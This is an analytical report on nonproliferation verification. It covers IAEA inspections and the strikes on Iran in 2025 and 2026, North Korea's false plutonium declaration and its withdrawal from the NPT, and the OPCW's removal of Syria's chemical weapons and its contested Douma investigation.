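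Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants and remained effective there. At Fordow in January 2023, they noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them, and samples they took contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran said this was an accidental fluctuation. The agency did not find that Iran had accumulated any material at that level.

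### What 440.9 kg of uranium amounts to

Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Grossi has spoken of ten bombs on that basis, but added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

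Iran would still have to enrich this material from 60% to the roughly 90% that bomb designers prefer. By the standard formula, that takes around 60 separative work units per bomb, about 1% of the work of enriching from natural uranium. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed would have needed a year to enrich natural uranium for one bomb, but starting from 60% they could do it in about five days, plus the time to rearrange them. Some uranium-235 would end up in the waste, so the stock would yield closer to nine bombs' worth than ten.

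Breakout time had therefore fallen from a year to something like a week. Iran would then have had to turn the gas into metal, shape it, and build a working device around it. Published estimates for those steps range from a few months to more than a year. Inspectors are much less likely to see that work because it can be done in an ordinary workshop.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

The IAEA's May 2025 report led its Board to find Iran in non-compliance on 12 June for failing since 2019 to explain the uranium at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors arranged to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the visit never took place.

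The United States joined the attack on 22 June and struck three nuclear sites. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in late August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, including at the bombed sites. The UN sanctions returned at the end of the month anyway. As the procedure's designers intended, Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but both governments refused to treat them as valid.

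By November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the strikes had spared but none of the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding details of the uranium stock, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* points out that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement before then.

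Much of the highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. ThePrint reported that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the uranium had survived. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance on satellite images and asked for access, but Iran refused. Grossi attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva that month, most recently on 26 February, to advise on verification. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit some nuclear sites, and the agency stopped its inspections once more.

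Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and is of little use for making a bomb. In September 2026, with fighting still flaring up, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Grossi appealed there for access on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China have vetoes. In 2006 both countries had voted for a similar referral and then allowed sanctions to pass. The evidence against Iran was no weaker in 2026, but Russia and China had much worse relations with the United States.

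The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such highly enriched uranium every month, but by mid-November 2026 the agency had not seen Iran's for 17 months. In a confidential report that month, which Reuters saw, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

These gaps are worse together. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, but a small plant could do the little enrichment that 60% uranium still needs to reach weapons grade. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they cannot say how many centrifuges Iran could install in such a plant. There is no public evidence that Iran has tried to enrich uranium this way, but the IAEA can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

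### Iran's complaints about the agency

Iran says the IAEA's reports helped to justify the attacks. It had already disputed the agency's impartiality in its formal reply to the May 2025 report, where it also suggested that saboteurs had contaminated the undeclared sites. The reply correctly noted that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60%, since the treaty sets no limit. The sabotage claim is harder to accept. Iran gave a similar explanation for the particles found in 2003, but that time physical evidence from Pakistan supported it. In a June 2025 statement to the Board, published on the IAEA's website, Grossi said that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or not answered them credibly, and had tried to sanitize the sites.

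The timing of the report was political. Western governments had the Board ask for it in November 2024, knowing that their power to restore UN sanctions would expire in October 2025. But the report's findings gave little support to the case for war. The agency wrote that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared weapons-related programme like Iran's earlier one, and American intelligence agencies took a similar view.

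The IAEA concluded that Iran had worked on a bomb in the past, and it has repeatedly said that it cannot guarantee the programme is peaceful now, but it has never said that Iran was building a bomb. Politicians often treated the lack of a guarantee as an accusation. When he announced the strikes of June 2025, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and was moving to build them. The number roughly matches the agency's figures, but the agency had not found that Iran was moving to build bombs. Grossi later told NBC News that inspectors had not identified a "systematic and structured programme to manufacture nuclear weapons", as Dawn reported, though he said the stockpile raised serious questions.

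Iran's foreign ministry also argues that the attacks caused the country's supposed non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But the Board made its finding the day before the first strike, and the finding concerned much older conduct. The argument is stronger against the later complaints about lack of access and missing uranium.

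The charge of leaking is difficult to test. Confidential IAEA reports on Iran regularly reach news agencies on the day member states receive them, and any of those states could be the source. Some Iranian officials go further and accuse the agency of helping Israel to find and kill scientists, but they have published no convincing proof. The IAEA wrote about Fakhrizadeh's role in 2011 and 2015, but the Security Council had already put his name on a public sanctions list in 2007. Still, Iran has grounds for caution, since the United States misused UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq. In a letter to the agency in late 2026, Iran mentioned an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

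Iran's complaint that the agency did not condemn the attacks has more merit. On 13 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and quoted General Conference resolutions under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and the agency's Statute. But he did not condemn Israel or the United States by name, and the Board passed no resolution against either.

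The Board had responded differently in 1981, when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. It condemned Israel within days, and the Security Council then did so unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. In 2025 the United States was one of the attackers, and it had a seat on the Board and a veto in the Security Council. The director-general could have used stronger words, but they would probably have strained his relations with the United States, the agency's largest funder, and changed nothing else.

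### The Western charge of stonewalling

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers accuse Iran of stonewalling and say no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, says that safe access is "materially impossible" during a war. But a written account of what became of the uranium would require no visit, and Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to provide that account without delay. The IAEA has asked for it since 2025 and has not received it.

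Iran's conduct before the bombing also supports the Western charge, because danger to inspectors cannot explain it. Iran altered Kalaye and Parchin before letting inspectors in, removed cameras from workshops that were not under attack at the time, and failed for six years to account for the uranium at the undeclared sites.

The Western account leaves out a good deal. From 2016 until February 2021 Iran accepted closer inspection than any other country, even after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran lost much of the economic benefit it had bargained for. The inspectors' worst loss of knowledge, about the enriched uranium, began when two governments bombed plants under inspection, and one of those governments now leads the complaint. Last September, in the latest joint statement in the series *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, the Western powers described the Board's duty to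 report non-compliance as mandatory. They also listed the occasions since June 2025 on which the Board had delayed reporting to give Iran more time. Using the duty as a bargaining tool may have been sensible diplomacy, but it weakens their claim that the matter is purely legal.

Iran also has a reason to withhold the location of its uranium even if it has no plan to build a bomb. Inspectors would have to report the location to the Board, and one of the Board's members has bombed Iran twice. Secrecy would also protect the material if Iran decided to use it in a weapon. The agency cannot determine from Vienna which motive Iran has, and it cannot promise Iran that nobody will use its findings to choose targets.

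In November 2026 Grossi proposed "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return in stages. President Masoud Pezeshkian had told Fox News in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In its latest letter to the agency, Iran repeated its commitment to safeguards but ruled out talks on monitoring while the American president was still threatening its nuclear sites.

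## North Korea: detection, expulsion and exit from the treaty

Iran remains a member of the NPT. North Korea is the only country that has announced it was leaving, which it did after the IAEA caught it in a false declaration. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that North Korea had about 60 nuclear warheads by March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*.

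### A false declaration

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise sell it power reactors, which never arrived. It then had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but took more than six years. In the meantime it started a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, of a type well suited to making plutonium, and began building a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. In its first report to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had extracted plutonium there only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. It put the amount at about 100 grams, far below the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

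Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and took wipe samples from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) describes what laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States found.

The residue in the glove boxes gave evidence of when plutonium had been extracted. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium that has already built up, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 indicates how much time has passed since then. After one year there is about one atom of americium for every 20 of plutonium-241, and after two years about one for every ten. The samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single operation in 1990 would have left residue of only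 one age.

The laboratories also compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, and chemical extraction cannot change the share of each. If the waste and the product had come from the same rods, their shares of plutonium-240 would have matched, but they did not. The fuel also appeared to have been in the reactor longer than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

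North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had got into the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that this might explain a few discrepancies, but it could not explain the glove boxes, which were in a plant that North Korea began building only around 1987. North Korea also produced few operating records to support its account.

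The laboratories could not tell how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because a wipe sample can show that a batch existed but gives little information about its size. If the extra fuel came from an old Soviet research reactor, the missing plutonium was at most a few tens of grams. If it came from the Yongbyon reactor, it could be several kilograms. Albright put the upper range at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

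### The special inspection

The waste could help narrow down how much plutonium North Korea had extracted. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more, meaning plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared. He explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

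The United States gave the agency satellite photographs of two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. At one, North Korea had covered the tanks with earth and planted trees. The other was a two-storey building whose lower floor was hidden behind banked soil, with trenches running towards the Radiochemical Laboratory. Two IAEA officials had visited this building in September 1992, before the agency had the photographs, and had seen what looked like an ordinary one-storey building with military equipment inside.

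North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally demanded a special inspection, the power that the IAEA had never used at an undeclared site in Iraq. The Board looked at the photographs in a closed session and backed Blix without a vote, giving North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993).

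The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council less than a year after the first inspection. The Council only invited North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In June, one day before North Korea's notice of withdrawal from the treaty was due to take effect, American diplomats persuaded it to suspend the notice.

### The freeze of 1994

The reactor's fuel rods were also evidence of its past operation. If the first load of fuel had been inside since 1986, as North Korea said, the rods would be more heavily irradiated than if North Korea had secretly replaced them in 1989. Irradiation also varies with a rod's position in the core, so inspectors needed to pick a few hundred rods from known positions as they came out. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel without the inspectors, working around the clock with a new machine. Within weeks, inspectors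 could no longer determine where each rod had been. North Korea later offered samples from the storage pond, but the agency rejected them as meaningless.

The Board cut off technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea responded by leaving the IAEA, though not the NPT. The United States proposed UN sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and restarted talks, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants and eventually dismantle them. In return it would get fuel oil and two modern power reactors costing about $4 billion, of a kind less useful for making bombs.

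Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, points out that the agency gave up early access to the suspected waste stores. North Korea did not have to open them until much of the reactor project was complete, which would take at least five years. The United States had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, provided that it made no more.

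Inspectors lived at Yongbyon from November 1994 until December 2002 and monitored five frozen facilities. The reactor's used fuel also stayed there and contained about 25 kg of plutonium by Albright's estimate, enough for four or five bombs. Construction stopped on two larger reactors, which would have raised North Korea's capacity to make plutonium more than tenfold. North Korea has never resumed work on them, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), and this is probably the freeze's most lasting result.

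### The collapse

In October 2002 an American envoy told North Korea that the United States knew it had a secret programme to enrich uranium. American officials said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied having admitted it. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carry out the *ROK-DPRK Joint Declaration of the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula* (1992, Nautilus Institute copy), in which North and South Korea pledged not to have enrichment plants. How far the programme had got by 2002 is still disputed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working centrifuge hall at Yongbyon.

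The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries in November. The promised power reactors were years behind schedule, so North Korea had little left to lose by ending the freeze. In late December it cut the IAEA's seals, disabled the agency's cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The last of them left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. It restarted the reactor and extracted the plutonium from the fuel that inspectors had monitored for eight years.

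North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. Inspectors came back in July 2007 under an agreement among six countries, including China and Russia, and North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower the following summer. But the six could not agree on how to verify what North Korea had already made. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and none has returned. It tested a second bomb the next month and four more by September 2017.

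### Did North Korea leave the treaty?

Article X lets a member leave the NPT if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council and say what the events are, but nobody has to approve its reasons.

North Korea argued in 2003 that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, so its withdrawal could take effect the next day. But Article X has no provision for pausing a notice. The three-month notice period is meant to give other governments time to respond, and they would have only a day if a country could resume a notice it had suspended ten years earlier. The dispute over North Korea's status had begun in 1993, when the anti-nuclear group WISE reported that North Korea considered itself already outside the treaty, while Western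 governments considered it still a member.

Even if North Korea needed to give fresh notice, the three-month notice period ended in April 2003. It is still a member only if the notice was invalid, for instance because it did not properly explain the events behind the withdrawal or because a state cannot use Article X to escape a breach. The other members have never ruled on this, and at their 2003 meeting the chairman put North Korea's nameplate away so that they would not have to. The Security Council has since demanded that North Korea "return" to the treaty, which implies that it left, while the IAEA still calls on it to carry out its safeguards agreement.

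That agreement lasts only as long as North Korea belongs to the NPT. If the withdrawal was valid, it ended North Korea's duty to admit inspectors to most of its nuclear sites. A 1977 agreement would come back into effect, but it covers only the Soviet research reactor and one other small facility. In 2009, after North Korea had tested two bombs, the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that leaving the treaty does not excuse earlier breaches.

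### The Security Council

The IAEA's Board referred North Korea to the Council again in February 2003. The Council discussed the matter in April but issued no resolution or statement. China opposed pressure on a neighbour whose collapse it feared, and the United States was invading Iraq and preferred to deal with North Korea through regional talks. Seoul also lies within range of North Korean artillery, so any threat of force put millions of people at risk.

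The Council imposed sanctions only after the 2006 test and tightened them after later tests and missile launches until 2017. The sanctions eventually banned most of North Korea's main exports and capped its oil imports. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed further sanctions.

Since 2009 a panel of eight experts had investigated breaches of these sanctions for the Council. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and its mandate ended a month later. Russia said the sanctions were outdated and should have an expiry date. The panel was also looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, which gave Russia a more immediate interest in ending it. The sanctions remain in force, because lifting them would need a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto.

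In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN to replace the UN panel. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto this team, but its findings are easier for other governments to dismiss because all 11 members are American allies or close partners, whereas the UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts.

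### What the IAEA can see in 2026

The agency now follows North Korea through satellite images and published material. In December 2023 it saw ice melting and steam rising where a new reactor at Yongbyon discharged its cooling water, and inferred that the reactor had started. In June 2026 North Korean media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring an enrichment plant, but did not say where it was. The IAEA matched the photographs to satellite images of a two-storey building under construction at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). It judged that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. It also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, another enrichment site, had started operating in January.

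In November Grossi told the Board that North Korea had built another extension to its original enrichment plant in about six weeks. Zwirko (2026), in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, notes that the news service NK Pro had reported the work in September. Without access, the agency has little advantage over private analysts who buy similar satellite images.

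Because the centrifuges are under roofs, the agency could not confirm how many each cascade has, how well they work or how often they run, according to Financial News (2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that the research group VERTIC estimated that all the known plants together could make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. That would be about 13 significant quantities, but the estimate depends on assumptions about those centrifuges.

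It is also still unclear whether North Korea replaced the reactor's first load of fuel in 1989, the question that started the crisis in 1992. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulated the waste that would exist in each case. Its method identified the correct history both times, so inspectors might still settle the question if they could sample the real tanks. The answer matters less now, because the simulated histories produced about 83 kg and 79 kg of plutonium by 2018, a difference of half a significant quantity.

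### Two lessons

Inspection in North Korea succeeded only with plutonium, at a site the inspectors could enter. Many supporters of the IAEA conclude that inspection worked and enforcement failed, and the events of 1992 and 1993 support that conclusion. The agency had improved its methods after Iraq, a government shared its intelligence, and the Board acted quickly. But inspectors lived at Yongbyon for eight years without finding the enrichment programme, because the freeze gave them no right to search for it elsewhere.

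Governments also seem to have had no good enforcement option, which the phrase "enforcement failed" leaves out. Fischer, who was critical of the Council, conceded that nobody seemed able to offer a credible alternative to the Agreed Framework. Sanctions needed China's consent, and an attack might have started a war that killed far more people than the reactor put at risk.

Critics of the treaty's design say that no regime should let a state that cheats leave and keep what it has made. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed that the UN Security Council decide in advance that a state found in non-compliance would stay under inspection even if it left the NPT. Other governments have suggested that a departing state should have to return any nuclear equipment it imported as a member. That requirement would have had little effect on North Korea, which built the Yongbyon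 reactor itself. Goldschmidt's rule would have removed the legal argument over withdrawal under Article X, but it would still have needed enforcing, since North Korea was already refusing inspections while it was indisputably a member.

The criticism of the Agreed Framework's design is strongest on the used fuel. For eight years, the plutonium for North Korea's first few bombs sat in a pond at Yongbyon under IAEA seals, which could reveal a theft but not prevent it. The agreement put off shipping the fuel abroad until the new power reactors were well advanced, because North Korea would not give up its main bargaining chip sooner. In Iraq, by contrast, the highly enriched uranium had been removed years before inspectors lost their access.

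## Syria: removing chemical weapons, naming the attackers and the dispute over Douma

In 2013 and 2014, during Syria's civil war, the OPCW and the United Nations removed from the country almost all the weapons chemicals that Bashar al-Assad's government had declared. The government had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons for years. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave it the job of officially identifying who carried out a chemical attack (attribution), in addition to establishing whether one had happened. Soon afterwards, critics accused it of suppressing its own inspectors' doubts about an attack on the town of Douma.

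### Ghouta and the removal of the stockpile

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to about 1,400. UN inspectors who were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations reached Ghouta within a week. They found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin, and more than 85% of the blood samples tested positive, according to The New Region's *Syria says commenced destruction of Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets.

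The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and the two powers agreed on terms in Geneva on 14 September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. On 27 September the Security Council unanimously made the plan binding in Resolution 2118, with a deadline of mid-2014. The convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, so the Council also authorized other countries to take Syria's and destroy them.

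Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to the blog Al-Bab (2025). That was more than the estimate of 1,000 tons in Associated Press' *Chemical weapons chief reports on Syria mission*, so the total itself gave little cause for suspicion. Most of the chemicals were ingredients rather than finished agents. Syria's troops made sarin by mixing two liquids shortly before an attack, because the ingredients were easier to store and ship than the sarin itself.

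By the end of October 2013 Syria had destroyed the key equipment at its declared plants, with inspectors checking the work. Syrian lorries then carried the chemicals through a war zone to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. The first load left in January 2014 and the last on 23 June, months behind schedule.

After street protests, Albania refused to host the destruction of the most dangerous chemicals, so the United States fitted out a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, to do it at sea. Its crew neutralized about 600 tonnes in the Mediterranean that summer, nearly all of it the main ingredient of sarin and the rest mustard agent. They mixed the chemicals with water and other reagents, which left a toxic liquid that could not be used as a weapon. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States disposed of that liquid and most of the other chemicals, and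 finished in January 2016.

No agency had removed a country's chemical arsenal during a war before. Nobody could use those 1,300 tonnes again, whatever else Syria had hidden. The operation depended on a threat of force and on Russia's willingness to press Syria, its ally. Both had faded by the time the OPCW began to question Syria's declaration.

### How the declaration proved false

In April 2014 the OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria had declared its entire chemical weapons programme. The team compared the declaration with Syrian documents, interviews with people who had worked in the programme, and samples from declared sites. When these did not match, the team opened an "outstanding issue" and asked Syria to explain.

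Syria's explanations often produced new contradictions. Syria said at first that it had kept few records. Inspectors found traces of ingredients for the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had declared neither. Syria insisted that one of its plants had never produced weapons, but the team concluded that the plant had produced nerve agents or loaded them into munitions. By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, usually after inspectors confronted it with evidence. That year it began refusing a visa to the team's lead expert, which delayed the next round of talks by more than two years.

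The OPCW's director-general reports on Syria every month. By May 2026 the agency had opened 26 issues and resolved seven of them, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

The OPCW detected Syria's deception early and reported it repeatedly, but it could not find what Syria had hidden. Its team could go only where the government allowed. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have demanded a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but none did. One risk was that Syria would empty the site before inspectors arrived, then cite their failure to find anything as proof of its innocence.

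Chlorine was a separate problem because the convention does not require states to declare or destroy ordinary stocks, which water-treatment works and factories need. Using it as a weapon is still a crime. Reports of helicopters dropping chlorine cylinders on rebel-held towns began in April 2014, while the ships were still loading at Latakia. Sarin was used again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired cruise missiles at the airbase it said the attack had come from.

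### Who carried out the attacks

The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place. Its mandate did not include identifying the attackers, so it could report that a helicopter had dropped chlorine but not whose helicopter it was, even though only the government was flying helicopters in the area.

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team of UN and OPCW investigators, to fill this gap. Over the next two years it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group (ISIS) for two. Nobody was punished, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the government's use of chlorine.

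In its last major finding, the mechanism concluded that the government had carried out the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Chemists compared sarin from the town with the sarin ingredient the OPCW had taken out of Syria in 2014, and found the same unusual impurities in both. The removal operation had therefore given investigators a reference sample of Syria's production.

Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on samples that others collected. The investigators had considered a visit too dangerous, and argued that they had enough evidence without one. They also reported that hospital records showed 57 patients arriving before the time of the attack, which helped their critics. They did not establish whether this came from bad record-keeping in the chaos or from an attempt at staging. The objections had some merit, but they did not explain the chemical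 match.

Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism issued that report. Russia blocked two further attempts to renew it in mid-November, and the mechanism then closed.

Western governments took the matter to the OPCW's conference of members, where no country has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, three months after a nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, Britain proposed that the OPCW's own staff identify perpetrators. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24. The decision, as quoted in a UN record, directed the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" in Syria for any case of likely chemical weapons use on which the joint mechanism had not reported.

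Russia argued that the convention gives the secretariat technical tasks, that the vote had in effect rewritten it, and that only the Security Council can assign blame. Supporters of the vote pointed to an article that makes the conference responsible for ensuring compliance. The text supports either reading, but Russia's position would have left the task of naming attackers to the Security Council, where Russia had just ended that work.

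The new Investigation and Identification Team had no power to prosecute or punish. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is enough to open a criminal case in many courts but well below what a conviction needs. Syria refused to let the team in. The team's fifth report, which the OPCW issued in January 2026, covered a chlorine attack near a hospital in Kafr Zeita that injured 35 people whom investigators could name.

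| Date | Place | Chemical | Investigators | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Joint mechanism | Government |
| March 2015 | Sarmin and Qmenas | Chlorine | Joint mechanism | Government |
| August 2015 | Marea | Mustard agent | Joint mechanism | ISIS |
| September 2015 | Marea | Mustard agent | OPCW | ISIS |
| September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Mustard agent | Joint mechanism | ISIS |
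| October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | OPCW | Government |
| March 2017 | Ltamenah (three attacks) | Sarin twice, chlorine once | OPCW | Government |
| April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Joint mechanism | Government |
| February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | OPCW | Government |
| April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | OPCW | Government |

In July 2020, after the team's report on Ltamenah, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. That was about the strongest penalty the OPCW could impose by itself, and it did not change Syria's conduct.

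### What investigators found at Douma

In April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, and government forces were bombarding it. On the evening of 7 April residents reported gas. Videos showed dozens of bodies in one apartment block and a yellow gas cylinder lying over a hole in its roof terrace. In another building, a second cylinder lay on a bed in a room with a hole in the ceiling. The next day the rebels agreed to leave. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene to provoke such an attack.

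The Fact-Finding Mission reached Damascus the same day but did not enter Douma until 21 April, after gunmen fired on a UN security team that went ahead of it. Residents had already buried the dead, and the inspectors never examined the bodies. They took samples, measured the damage and interviewed witnesses in Damascus and in another country.

In their final report, published in March 2019, they ruled out nerve agents, which were suspected in some early accounts, and found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. Wood from the buildings contained compounds that can form when chlorine reacts with the natural chemicals in timber. Outside experts in three countries modelled the impacts and judged that the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from the air.

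The report assigned no blame because the mission still had no mandate to do so. But the rebels in Douma had no aircraft, so whether people blamed the government depended on the engineering question of whether the cylinders had fallen from the sky.

### The leaked assessment and the dissenting inspectors

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked document by Ian Henderson, an experienced OPCW inspector who had taken measurements at Douma. Henderson had concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air. He thought a cylinder that had broken through reinforced concrete should have been more damaged. The hole in the terrace looked to him like one made by a mortar shell or rocket, and he noted a similar hole on a nearby building. He also thought the cylinder on the bed could not have come through the ceiling and left its valve and fittings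 in the condition inspectors found. The final report did not mention his assessment.

That November WikiLeaks published a June 2018 email from a second inspector, later named as Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft the mission's interim report. Whelan complained that managers had changed the draft to say that the cylinders had likely released chlorine. The laboratories had found chlorine compounds mostly at a few parts per billion, which he thought household bleach could explain. He also objected that a section on victims' symptoms had been removed. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists had told OPCW staff in June 2018 that heavy foaming at the mouth so soon after exposure did not fit chlorine poisoning.

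The OPCW ordered an inquiry into the breach of confidentiality. The inquiry, which did not reassess the science, found in February 2020 that both men had breached their obligations. It said that Henderson had assisted the mission but was not a member of it, and that Whelan had never entered Douma and had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Fernando Arias, then director-general, called them "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". Their supporters responded with more leaked documents, which they said showed that both men had played larger roles.

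### The attribution report of 2023

The Investigation and Identification Team investigated Douma again and published its findings in January 2023. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had taken off from Dumayr airbase and dropped the two cylinders between 7:10 and 7:40 p.m. The cylinder that landed on the apartment block burst and released its chlorine quickly, killing 43 people whom investigators could name. The other broke only partly and leaked slowly.

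The team drew on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples and more than 19,000 files, including videos and flight records. It commissioned new modelling of the impacts and new chemical analysis, and it considered whether someone had staged the scene. It asked Syria and Russia for evidence of staging and received nothing concrete that it could check.

The cylinders were no longer available. The OPCW had told Syria not to move them, but in July 2021 Syria reported that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them the month before, about 60 km from where inspectors had last seen them.

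### Which objections were answered

Whelan's complaint about the draft interim report was largely justified, and the OPCW acted on it without saying so. The version it published in July 2018 listed the chlorine compounds and did not claim that the cylinders had probably released chlorine. Many later accounts wrongly described his email as a protest against the published report.

His point about trace quantities is weaker against the final report. Chlorine gas disperses within hours, so small residues two weeks later are poor evidence of how much there was at first. Bleach might explain one sample, but it is a poorer explanation for a pattern across wood and other materials close to the cylinders. Critics still fairly object that the inspectors took too few samples from unaffected places nearby to show what was normal in Douma.

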